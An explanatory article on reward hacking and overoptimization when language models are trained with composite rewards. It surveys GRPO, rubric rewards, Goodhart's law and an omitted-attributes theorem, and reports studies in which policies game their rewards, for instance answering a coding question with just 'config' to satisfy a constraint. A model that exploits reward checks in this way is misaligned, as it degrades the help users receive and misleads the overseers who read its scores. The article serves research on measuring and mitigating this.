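# Measuring the decline of qualities that a composite reward does not check

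## What a composite reward checks and what it leaves out

Developers of large language models usually finish training with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a procedure gives each response a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For many tasks one score isn't enough, so developers add several together to form a composite reward. The scores might come from a program that checks the final answer, a second model that works through a checklist, and a test of format. A composite reward covers only some of the qualities users care about in a response, and the others can get worse while the reward rises. A chart of the reward won't show this decline, so finding out whether and when it began requires measurements from outside the reward.

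### How the training works

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for producing a response to each prompt. A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it, GRPO compares several answers to one question and makes the policy more like the better ones. In each step the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response *i* receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then turns the rewards into "advantages":

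Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Each update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on how much it can change the model.

Suppose four responses to a health question receive rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The two middle responses get the same advantage even if one is 120 words long and the other 600, because the formula uses only the reward.

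Standard GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, often the policy before this stage of training. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the average of log P − log Q over responses written by the current policy, where P and Q are the probabilities that the current policy and the reference model give each response. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. This penalty gives some protection to good habits that no score covers, but it also holds back improvements. Developers save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, which an evaluator later examines.

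### What goes into the sum

The simplest component is a verifiable reward, a score that a program computes. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* gives the usual examples, such as code that passes its tests or a number that matches the known solution. These checks are harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences, but they only work when a program can check the outcome, which it can't do for advice about a medical symptom.

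Rubrics fill that gap. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines a rubric as a set of weighted criteria for one prompt, each scored 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its ten criteria include naming exactly five artifacts and choosing each from a different culture and period. A language model, called the *training judge*, does the scoring. Under "explicit aggregation", the judge scores the criteria one at a time and a formula takes the weighted average. Under "implicit aggregation", the judge sees the whole list and gives an overall score itself.

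The composite reward puts such components together, usually as a weighted sum:

R = Σₖ wₖRₖ

where Rₖ is the score from component k and wₖ its weight. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training agents that write research reports, gives a weight of 0.5 to the rubric score, 0.2 to format, 0.2 to citation quality and 0.1 to the use of search tools. *V-Rubrics* (2026) blends an answer check with a rubric score, as αR_ans + (1 − α)R_rub, and lets certain listed mistakes cancel the credit. There is a good reason to mix: a survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites work in which verifiable and rubric rewards together outperformed either alone. A sum does have the property, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out for the criteria within a rubric, that easy points can make up for a critical failure, and this can distort training.

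An *unchecked quality* is a property that matters to users but is neither a component of the sum nor a criterion inside a component. Whether a quality is checked can vary between training runs. The museum rubric, for example, has a criterion against unnecessary detail. In a rubric-writing prompt for science questions, which Lambert also reprints, concision is an optional criterion, to be included if brevity is valued. If the rubric writer leaves it out, the reward does not check concision.

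### Misjudged and unchecked qualities

A rising reward can mislead because a component misjudges what it is meant to check. For example, a criterion requires a drug's dose and its main side effect, but the judge marks it as met when the response gives only the dose. A rising reward can also mislead when every component works perfectly but the response gets worse in a way that none of them checks.

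Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) study this distinction in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calling the misjudgments "verifier failure" and the omissions "rubric-design limitations". They tested for misjudgments by giving the same responses and rubrics to a stronger panel of judges, and for omissions by having strong judges compare responses without a rubric. In a medical run with a strong training judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

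A better judge model corrects only errors in scoring the criteria that the rubric includes. If the rubric has no criterion for concision, even the best model's score will contain no information about concision.

Programmatic checks also miss some qualities of a response. DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model, R1-Zero, on rule-based rewards for accuracy and format (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) found responses that satisfied every programmatic constraint but failed to answer the request.

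The general principle is economist Charles Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In reinforcement learning, it takes the form of reward hacking, where a policy raises its reward in ways that don't serve the goal behind the reward, or that harm it. Overoptimization is training past the point where true quality peaks, while the reward still rises. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy can score just as well on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what people wanted.

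### Why an unchecked quality falls

One might expect a quality with no reward attached to stay roughly where it was. Often it doesn't.

One reason unchecked qualities decline is that they compete with rewarded ones for limited space in a response and the reader's limited patience. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), training on a rubric reward raised a model's score on the benchmark CL-bench from 22.8 to 24.6 and made its reasoning and answers much longer. When the researchers added a penalty for long reasoning, the reasoning shortened and the score fell to 20.91, below where it had been before reinforcement learning. This is not quite a test of concise writing, because the penalty applied to the reasoning and not directly to the answer, but it does show a trade-off between brevity and score. DeepSeek found a milder trade-off when it added a reward for language consistency, which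 made R1 more readable but slightly worse at its tasks.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models this competition by adapting Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 analysis of workers whose pay depends on only some of their tasks. A policy divides a fixed budget of effort among qualities. A checked quality has the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is its true importance, r its weight in the reward, and λ the degree to which the reward drives behavior. For an unchecked quality, r is zero and the weight is only (1 − λ)w, so effort shifts toward the qualities the reward covers. This shift is relative to the ideal division of effort, not to the policy before training, so a quality could receive too little effort and still be better than it was at the start.

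The other reason is that some unchecked qualities looked safe only because they accompanied the rewarded features in the starting policy's responses. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated under ordinary driving. But optimizing speed hard enough breaks the correlation and makes commutes worse than under the baseline driving policy. The paper reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases like this, in which a proxy correlates with the true reward at first but optimizing it leaves the true reward below its starting level. In a chatbot, the responses that mentioned more relevant facts may at first also have been the more careful ones, but training on the number of facts mentioned gives a careless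 response the same reward as a careful one with equally many facts.

Neither mechanism always holds. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the number of validation responses with a perfect rubric score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81 at the best checkpoint, while average length fell by a third, from 1,097 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) to 733. Length showed no steady trend over the whole run, so the drop may partly reflect the choice of checkpoint. Still, the result is a reason to measure the direction of change rather than assume that rubric training always produces longer answers.

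### The omitted-attributes theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make a stronger theoretical claim about competition. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, first presented at NeurIPS in 2020, they examine when optimizing an incomplete objective must end badly. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a machine optimizes a proxy that includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. The attributes share a limit, because a function C(s) that increases with each of them may not exceed zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine optimizes until the proxy is as high as these constraints allow.

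If this process converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not have converged.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the floor is harmful. For any level of utility, however low, optimization is certain to end at or below that level if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough and if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact, for every utility level.) Diminishing returns are one way to meet this last condition. Roughly, this means that each further unit of resources devoted to an attribute adds less utility than the one before, with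 the gain shrinking toward zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. For example, if no attribute can fall below zero and the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility starts at 16. Shifting resources evenly toward the first two raises utility to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, so a check at that point would show an improvement. If the shift continues until the proxy reaches its maximum, the attributes end at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and utility falls to 14.1, lower than at the start.

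How much of this carries over to language models depends on the assumptions, and NeurIPS (2020), in its published meta-review of the paper, recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. Several of the assumptions are shaky here:

- **The floor.** With a high floor the loss is limited. A concision rating on a 1–7 scale cannot fall below 1, though the harm to users might not be limited in the same way.
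- **Free trade-offs.** The proof needs to lower one attribute without disturbing the others. Wang and Huang note that an unchecked quality can "free-ride" on a checked one when the same effort produces both, as careful reasoning may improve accuracy and coherence together. This weakens the distortion without generally removing it.
- **Complete optimization.** Real training stops after some number of steps, often with a KL penalty in place. The theorem describes the end of the road and is silent on whether a given checkpoint has passed the peak, a question for formal models of overoptimization.

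Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also relax their model in two ways. First, if the machine can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, gains in the proxy are real gains, but the machine must then protect a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Second, the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals, always including the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between revisions. The person must also know the current state of the attributes the proxy leaves out, and for a language model this requires measuring them.

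### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer health questions. Half the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer, and half from a rubric that lists facts and warnings a good response should contain. Neither covers concision, which people rate separately on a scale of 1 to 7. All the figures in this example are made up.

| | Weight | Before training | After training |
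|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Rubric score | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Composite reward | – | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Rated concision (1–7) | none | 5.5 | 3.0 |

The reward rises by 0.16, and 0.15 of that comes from the rubric. Each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a rubric criterion, and no term in the reward penalizes length. These numbers are plausible. In the medical run described above, Mahmoud and colleagues' judges, who used a 1–7 scale and did not have the rubric, rated completeness 1.07 points higher and concision 2.91 points lower.

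We can't tell from the table whether the new model is worse, because the rubric gain might be partly an illusion and the answer also depends on how much users care about concision. The gain could be checked by having a *reference judge*, a stronger model that plays no part in the reward, apply the same rubric. A score of 0.78 would suggest that the added content is real and the problem is what the rubric omits, while a score of 0.55 would suggest that the training judge is lenient. Concision, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 to 0.33. If it deserves more than about 28% of the total weight, with the existing reward taking the rest, the trained model is worse overall. Below that, the trained model is better, provided the gains are real.

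For a real run, an evaluator first chooses which qualities to measure. The evaluator then rehearses with an artificial gold standard, a setting in which a trusted score stands in for true quality, to see whether the method catches a known decline. Next, a reference judge regrades the saved checkpoints, the evaluator tests whether the policy's ways of exploiting the reward also raise that judge's scores, and people rate responses to prompts held out from training. This yields a *proxy score*, from the reward or the training judge, and a *gold score*, from whatever stands in for true quality. The difference between the two scores on the same responses is the *proxy-gold gap*, and the training step at which they start to diverge is the *onset*. After finding the onset, the evaluator has to tell a real decline from noise, look for declines that nobody thought to measure, trace the cause, and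 decide what to change.

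## Choosing which qualities to measure

Researchers tend to measure the quality they set out to improve and little else. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the code that language models write, and only 70 of them measured any quality beyond the intended one. If a technique made code more secure but harder to read, most of these studies would have missed the loss of readability. An evaluator can avoid this by listing the qualities to measure before training starts, when nobody knows which results will look good.

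### Drawing up the list

The first draft of the list should cover the qualities a good response needs, whether or not the reward scores them. A published standard sometimes supplies many of these. ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, names nine characteristics, and Kadam applies four of them to generated code: correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security. For the invented health model in the previous section, the list might include a correct answer, the relevant facts and warnings, concision, no false statements, and confidence that matches the evidence.

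Next, the evaluator crosses off the list only the qualities that the reward scores. In the health example, the answer check covers whether the answer is correct, and the rubric covers whether the response includes the facts and warnings. Rubrics tend to list what a response should include rather than what it should leave out, so avoiding false or unnecessary statements usually stays on the list.

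Each remaining quality then gets a measure, a starting value and a maximum acceptable drop. The measure includes the prompts, the sampling settings and, if a model does the rating, its exact instructions. The starting value is the policy's score before this stage of training, under the same conditions. Many studies lack a starting value because they compare two trained models, one of which had an extra term in its reward. This comparison shows how much lower the quality is without the extra term, but the model trained without it may still be better than it was at the start.

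The tolerated drop depends on how much the quality matters. Suppose the health developer hopes for a reward gain of 0.16 and thinks concision deserves 40% of the total weight and the existing reward the other 60%. The weighted gain is 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096, which would offset a fall in concision of 0.096 / 0.4 = 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.4 points on the 1–7 scale. The tolerance should be smaller than this, so that the gain outweighs the loss, but larger than the noise in the measure, so that false alarms don't stop good runs.

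In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule while training models to make fewer false statements. They stopped training if a checkpoint dropped more than 10% on any of ten benchmarks of general ability. They evidently didn't apply the rule to every model in the paper, since one comparison model lost 22.8% of its score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval.

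Several qualities have declined in published experiments, and these are good candidates for a first draft of the list. No list will contain every quality that might decline, and detecting the ones nobody thought of requires other methods.

### Answering the request

A program can easily check whether a response contains exactly five numbers. The benchmark IFBench adds constraints like this to ordinary requests and measures how often a model satisfies them. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* adds a second score, for which a strong language model rates how well the response answers the request on a scale from 1 to 10.

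The researchers trained five model configurations with GRPO: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. The roughly 95,000 training prompts each carried one to five constraints, and the reward was the fraction of those constraints that the response satisfied. Averaged over the five configurations, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, and it fell in every configuration.

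In one test prompt, a user asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a short explanation that met the constraint and was rated 7 for quality. After training, it answered only "config", which also met the constraint but was rated 1. Quality also fell on average, by 1.26 points among prompts where a model passed the constraint check both before and after training, and by 2.05 points where it failed before and passed after.

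The rating has two flaws. The judge is told to consider depth, which may favor long answers, and the trained models wrote shorter ones. The judge is also told to consider how well the response conforms to the constraints, which overlaps with what the reward scores. This overlap should favor the trained models, but their ratings still fell.

Publicly released models show a similar decline. The OLMo 3 family includes three matched pairs of checkpoints, each with one from before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and one from after. The earlier checkpoint comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave lower-quality responses. OLMo 3's training mixed constraint-following with other tasks, so this comparison doesn't show that the constraint checks alone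 caused the decline.

Frontier models that satisfied more constraints tended to answer the request less well. All of them did well on requests without a constraint, and adding one lowered quality most in the models with the highest constraint scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, scored 9.33 for quality on an explanation without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. These models have no matched checkpoint from before training, so any explanation of the cause is a guess, but anyone who ranks them by constraint satisfaction alone will miss the drop in quality.

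The paper's repair, called CALIF, starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every response. The reward uses the constraint check as a proxy for the first term on the right, but has no proxy for the second, which is how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without constraints.

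Simply adding a reward for that likelihood backfires, because repetitive text is very predictable. When the researchers tried it on Qwen3-1.7B, average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore sets a floor and a ceiling for each prompt:

1. Before training, the policy writes one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone.
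2. The method computes the average log-probability per token of both responses, given only the request. The constrained response sets the floor and the unconstrained one the ceiling.
3. During training, a response below the floor earns just its constraint score. Between floor and ceiling it earns a bonus of 0.1 as well, provided it satisfies at least one constraint. Above the ceiling it earns nothing.

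With this reward, average constraint satisfaction reached 34.64, and quality reached 4.59, slightly above its starting value. However, constraint satisfaction rose by only 7.66 points instead of 17.95. On Qwen3-1.7B, a KL penalty strong enough to restore the original quality raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.22 to 23.00, while CALIF raised it to 28.78. CALIF also beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other instruction-following benchmarks, while the constraint reward alone did so in 14 of 45.

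### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A reward for correct answers does not depend on confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with such a reward and tested it on five math benchmarks.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence and computes

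ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |accuracy in B − average confidence in B|

where B is a bin, |B| the number of answers in it and N the total number of answers. Ma and colleagues add positive calibration error (PCE), which keeps only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and so measures overconfidence. Taking the probability of the whole response as the model's confidence, average PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 while accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. PCE also rose on all three code benchmarks in a separate experiment.

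But other measures of the same math models improved. ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, and PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when the model had to state its confidence as a number. An evaluator who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either an improvement or a decline.

AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, fell for both kinds of confidence, from 0.796 to 0.749 for one and from 0.609 to 0.532 for the other. The most likely explanation is that the trained model was right more often, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, but that its confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

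The published PCE formula drops terms from the ECE sum, so PCE should never exceed ECE, yet after training PCE was 0.362 and ECE was 0.248. The reported PCE values may have been calculated by dividing by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of the number of all answers. Results from the formula as printed therefore cannot safely be compared with these figures.

### False statements

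An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that factual accuracy is worth measuring even when the reward includes a judge's rating of overall quality. As a comparison for their own method, they trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on a language model's 0–10 rating of each response. To measure false statements in long answers, they had GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims and a smaller model check every claim against retrieved documents. The share of incorrect claims rose from 61.9% to 65.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 66.2% to 68.1% for Qwen3-4B.

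The rises were small, and they didn't extend to short factual questions, where the share of wrong answers fell by about two points for both models. In one of the paper's examples, correcting a factual error in a response raised the judge's score by only 0.1, which suggests why a general rating does so little to improve accuracy.

The same training lowered scores on IFEval, a benchmark of constraints checked by a program, from 87.2 to 82.2 for the larger model and from 86.1 to 74.3 for the smaller one. The reverse happened in the instruction-following study, where rewarding the constraints lowered the judge's rating.

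A model can also lower its share of false claims by saying less. Chen and colleagues' own method gives a reward of 1 when a verifier finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. It had a desirable effect on biographies, cutting the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6 while correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. But when the KL penalty was too weak, the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers. An evaluator should therefore record the number of correct claims as well as the error rate.

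### Diversity

Many problems have several correct solutions, and a user may want to choose among them. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training can reduce this variety even when all correct solutions earn the same reward. Training reinforces a solution more often if the policy already samples it often, which makes that solution even more frequent. A rare solution may stop appearing, and then training can't reinforce it.

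The obvious measure of diversity, the number of distinct correct solutions in, say, eight attempts, also rises with accuracy. Suppose a problem has two solutions, and a policy succeeds on 20% of attempts, using each solution equally often. In eight attempts it finds 1.14 distinct solutions on average. After training, it always succeeds but uses one solution 90% of the time. The average rises to 1.57, although the policy's correct answers have become far more uniform.

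d'Aliberti and colleagues instead use the probability that two correct responses differ:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q²

where each q is the share of correct responses that use a given solution. (The letters stand for pairwise correct-mode diversity.) In the example it falls from 0.5 to 0.18. They built problems for which a program can both check a solution and tell it apart from others, then trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms in five domains. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the starkest case, the number of Python problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to 22.

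Accuracy can improve without this loss of diversity. When the researchers stored one example of each solution found during training and kept training on all of them equally, both accuracy and diversity improved on average. However, their count does not measure whether the extra solutions are good, and they acknowledge that some could be costly or risky.

Diversity also declines on ordinary math problems. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares correct responses before and after GRPO on six benchmarks, using three measures of diversity. Diversity fell in all 18 comparisons. On the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, one measure dropped from 0.59 to 0.38.

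Training can also narrow the set of problems a model can solve at all. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), training often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k. Some problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems that it once could.

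### Code quality

Automatic tests check whether a program works, and the evidence on how training with them affects a program's other qualities is mixed. The clearest decline is in restraint when editing. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models to fix bugs, rewarding them only for passing tests. They then measured edit precision, roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed, and asked the models to debug 1,512 programs that had no bugs. The figures below are percentages before and after training.

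| Model size | Repairs passing tests | Edit precision | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 36.5 → 55.1 | 35.8 → 30.0 | 30.6 → 19.3 | 19.3 → 17.8 |
| 9B | 41.2 → 63.9 | 43.9 → 41.7 | 36.6 → 30.7 | 18.7 → 11.4 |
| 27B | 72.9 → 76.3 | 49.8 → 43.2 | 31.1 → 26.9 | 15.5 → 12.6 |

The trained models edited correct code more often but broke it less often. The average number of edited lines fell slightly for the 4B and 9B models, so a count of lines would not have shown the drop in precision. Adding a reward for precise edits raised the 4B model's precision to 64.9% without lowering its pass rate.

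The common measures of maintainability are static, meaning that a program computes them from the code without running it. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined several into a score that covers complexity, unused code, security flaws and similar faults. They trained models with and without this score in the reward. Human annotators, who did not know which model wrote which code, preferred the code from the model trained with the score in 78.6% of 159 pairs. This compares two trained models, so it doesn't show that quality declined from its level at the start of training.

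Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measured maintainability more directly. They had an AI agent make a further change to code written by either a person or an agent, then checked whether the change passed its tests. Agents usually did worse on agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points, although in a few comparisons they did as well or better. Differences in input validation and error handling predicted the gap better than static measures, which mostly failed to explain it.

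*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) examines 100 sequences of changes to real Python projects and reaches a different conclusion. It also finds a disadvantage when agents build on their own earlier work, but attributes it to test failures the agents had left unfixed, not to code that was harder to maintain. That can't be the whole explanation for the gap Patel and colleagues found, because they kept only first-stage code that passed the existing tests. Neither study compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, so neither can show that training on tests caused the problem.

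Results on security are mixed. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved security overall, but that PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, lowered a joint score for function and security by 2.0%. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), 48.1% of a 7B model's programs were safe after training with the security term removed from the reward, about the same as the 47.6% before training. Security did not decline, but this is weak evidence about test-based rewards because the rest of that reward scored format, length and similarity to the original model's code, which would tend to hold security steady.

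Security is still worth measuring separately when the reward includes it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) trained models with rewards that combined unit tests with various security scores. With two of those scores, a 3B model's reward kept rising while its joint score for function and security on new problems eventually fell.

*RLPF* (2026) measured efficiency. It found that 36.6% of the correct programs from a model trained only for correctness were no faster than a baseline, compared with 15.0% for a model whose reward included performance. Like Robeyns and Aitchison's result, this compares two trained models.

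### A starting list

The costs below assume that the evaluator already has the responses to be graded, and most rows need some adapting to the task.

| Quality | Measure | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the request | Rating from 1 to 10 by a strong model | One judge call per response | May favor long answers |
| Concision | Word count, or a rating by people | Almost nothing, or the raters' time | A word count can't separate padding from needed detail |
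| Calibration | PCE together with AUROC | Little, if the correct answers are known | Results depend on how the evaluator defines confidence |
| Factual accuracy | Share of false claims, with the number of correct ones | Document retrieval and a check of every claim | The share can fall because the model says less |
| Diversity of solutions | PCMD | Several responses per prompt, and a program that tells solutions apart | Needs enough correct responses, and ignores whether the alternatives are useful |
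| Restraint in editing | Edit precision, and share of correct programs left alone | Known repairs and many test runs | Treats a harmless improvement as a fault |
| Maintainability, static | Faults found by an analyzer | Under a second per program in Robeyns and Aitchison's setup | Kadam found that feeding an analyzer's complaints back to a model cut the faults, but a judge rated the code lower |
| Maintainability, direct | Success of a later change to the code | A second agent run per task | Depends on the later agent's ability |
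| Security | Share of programs that both work and resist attack | Functional tests plus a detector or real exploits | Detector warnings alone can fall without more programs being both working and secure |
| Efficiency | Running time of correct programs against a baseline | Repeated timed runs | Timings are noisy and hard to compare across tasks |

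## Rehearsing with an artificial gold standard

An evaluator with a list of qualities and a measure for each still can't be sure that the measures would detect a decline, because nobody knows the true quality of the responses in a real training run. People could rate responses at every checkpoint, but tracking quality over the whole run this way takes many ratings. A rehearsal replaces these ratings with a trusted model's score. The evaluator records this score as the reward rises but doesn't use it in training.

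### How the design works

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, developed the method at OpenAI. They used reward models, which are language models that give each response a single number and learn from examples which of two responses a person would prefer. The experiment runs as follows:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters plays the part of the human. Its score is the gold score.
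2. The policy writes pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the response with the higher gold score in each pair counts as preferred. This produces 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers set aside for testing.
3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn from the remaining comparisons. These are the proxies.
4. An optimizer pushes the policy toward responses that one of the proxies scores highly. The gold model has no influence on this step.
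5. Both models score the resulting responses, and the researchers plot the two scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy. They shift each scale so that the starting policy averages zero.

The labels contain no human error or disagreement, so any difference between the two scores is due to the proxy's size and limited training data.

Gao and colleagues used two optimizers. One was reinforcement learning (RL) with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: the policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the answer. Its KL divergence follows directly from n:

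KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. Choosing the best of 10 responses gives a KL of 1.4, and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

### The two curves

With both optimizers, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score if d is the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

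RL: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here a reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and b reflects how fast the gain shrinks. The researchers fit both constants to the data separately for each optimizer.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak comes at d = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b). For RL the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b times that d. The constants in this example are invented:

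| | Best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.2) | RL (a = 1, b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.48 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 | 20.1 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 25 | 148 |

A KL of 6.25 corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Choosing from 60,000 instead would take over 40 times as much computation and lower the gold score from 1.25 to 1.16.

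The RL peak is very sensitive to b. If b falls from 0.4 to 0.35, the peak moves from a KL of 20 to 41, whereas the same proportional change in b moves the peak in the best-of-n example only from 6.25 to 8.2. A peak predicted by fitting the RL curve to early checkpoints is therefore likely to have a large error.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10. It predicted the new gold scores well, but they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The RL curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

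The rise and fall doesn't depend on a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO and two related methods, which don't use one. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. For the gold score, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. This is a looser design than Gao's, because GPT-4 did not supply the training labels. The models' win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased. When the KL constraint was loose, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

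Gao's RL formula fit these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fit them about equally well. So the general shape of the curve is better established than the exact equation.

KL is also a poor measure for comparing optimizers. RL needed a much larger KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two optimizers looked much more alike, although RL reached a higher peak gold score.

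### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and later peaks. In the RL experiments, *a* could stay the same for every proxy size, while *b* fell steadily as the proxy grew. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also found a benefit from size. It trained policies to write stories, with language models judging which of two stories was better. The gold model was a judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, judges that answered without reasoning became more useful as they grew, up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

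A more accurate judge isn't always a better one to train against, though. Gao and colleagues guessed that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, and found weak evidence for this. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before answering with answer-only judges. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings.

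The gold model was an answer-only judge, so it may have favored judges of its own kind. When a different model compared the best outputs, it preferred those from answer-only training in only 42 of 80 cases. A second result involves only checkpoints of one reasoning judge, where a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. This is one experiment with one gold model, but it is enough reason to compare judges by rehearsing with them and not just by their accuracy on a fixed test.

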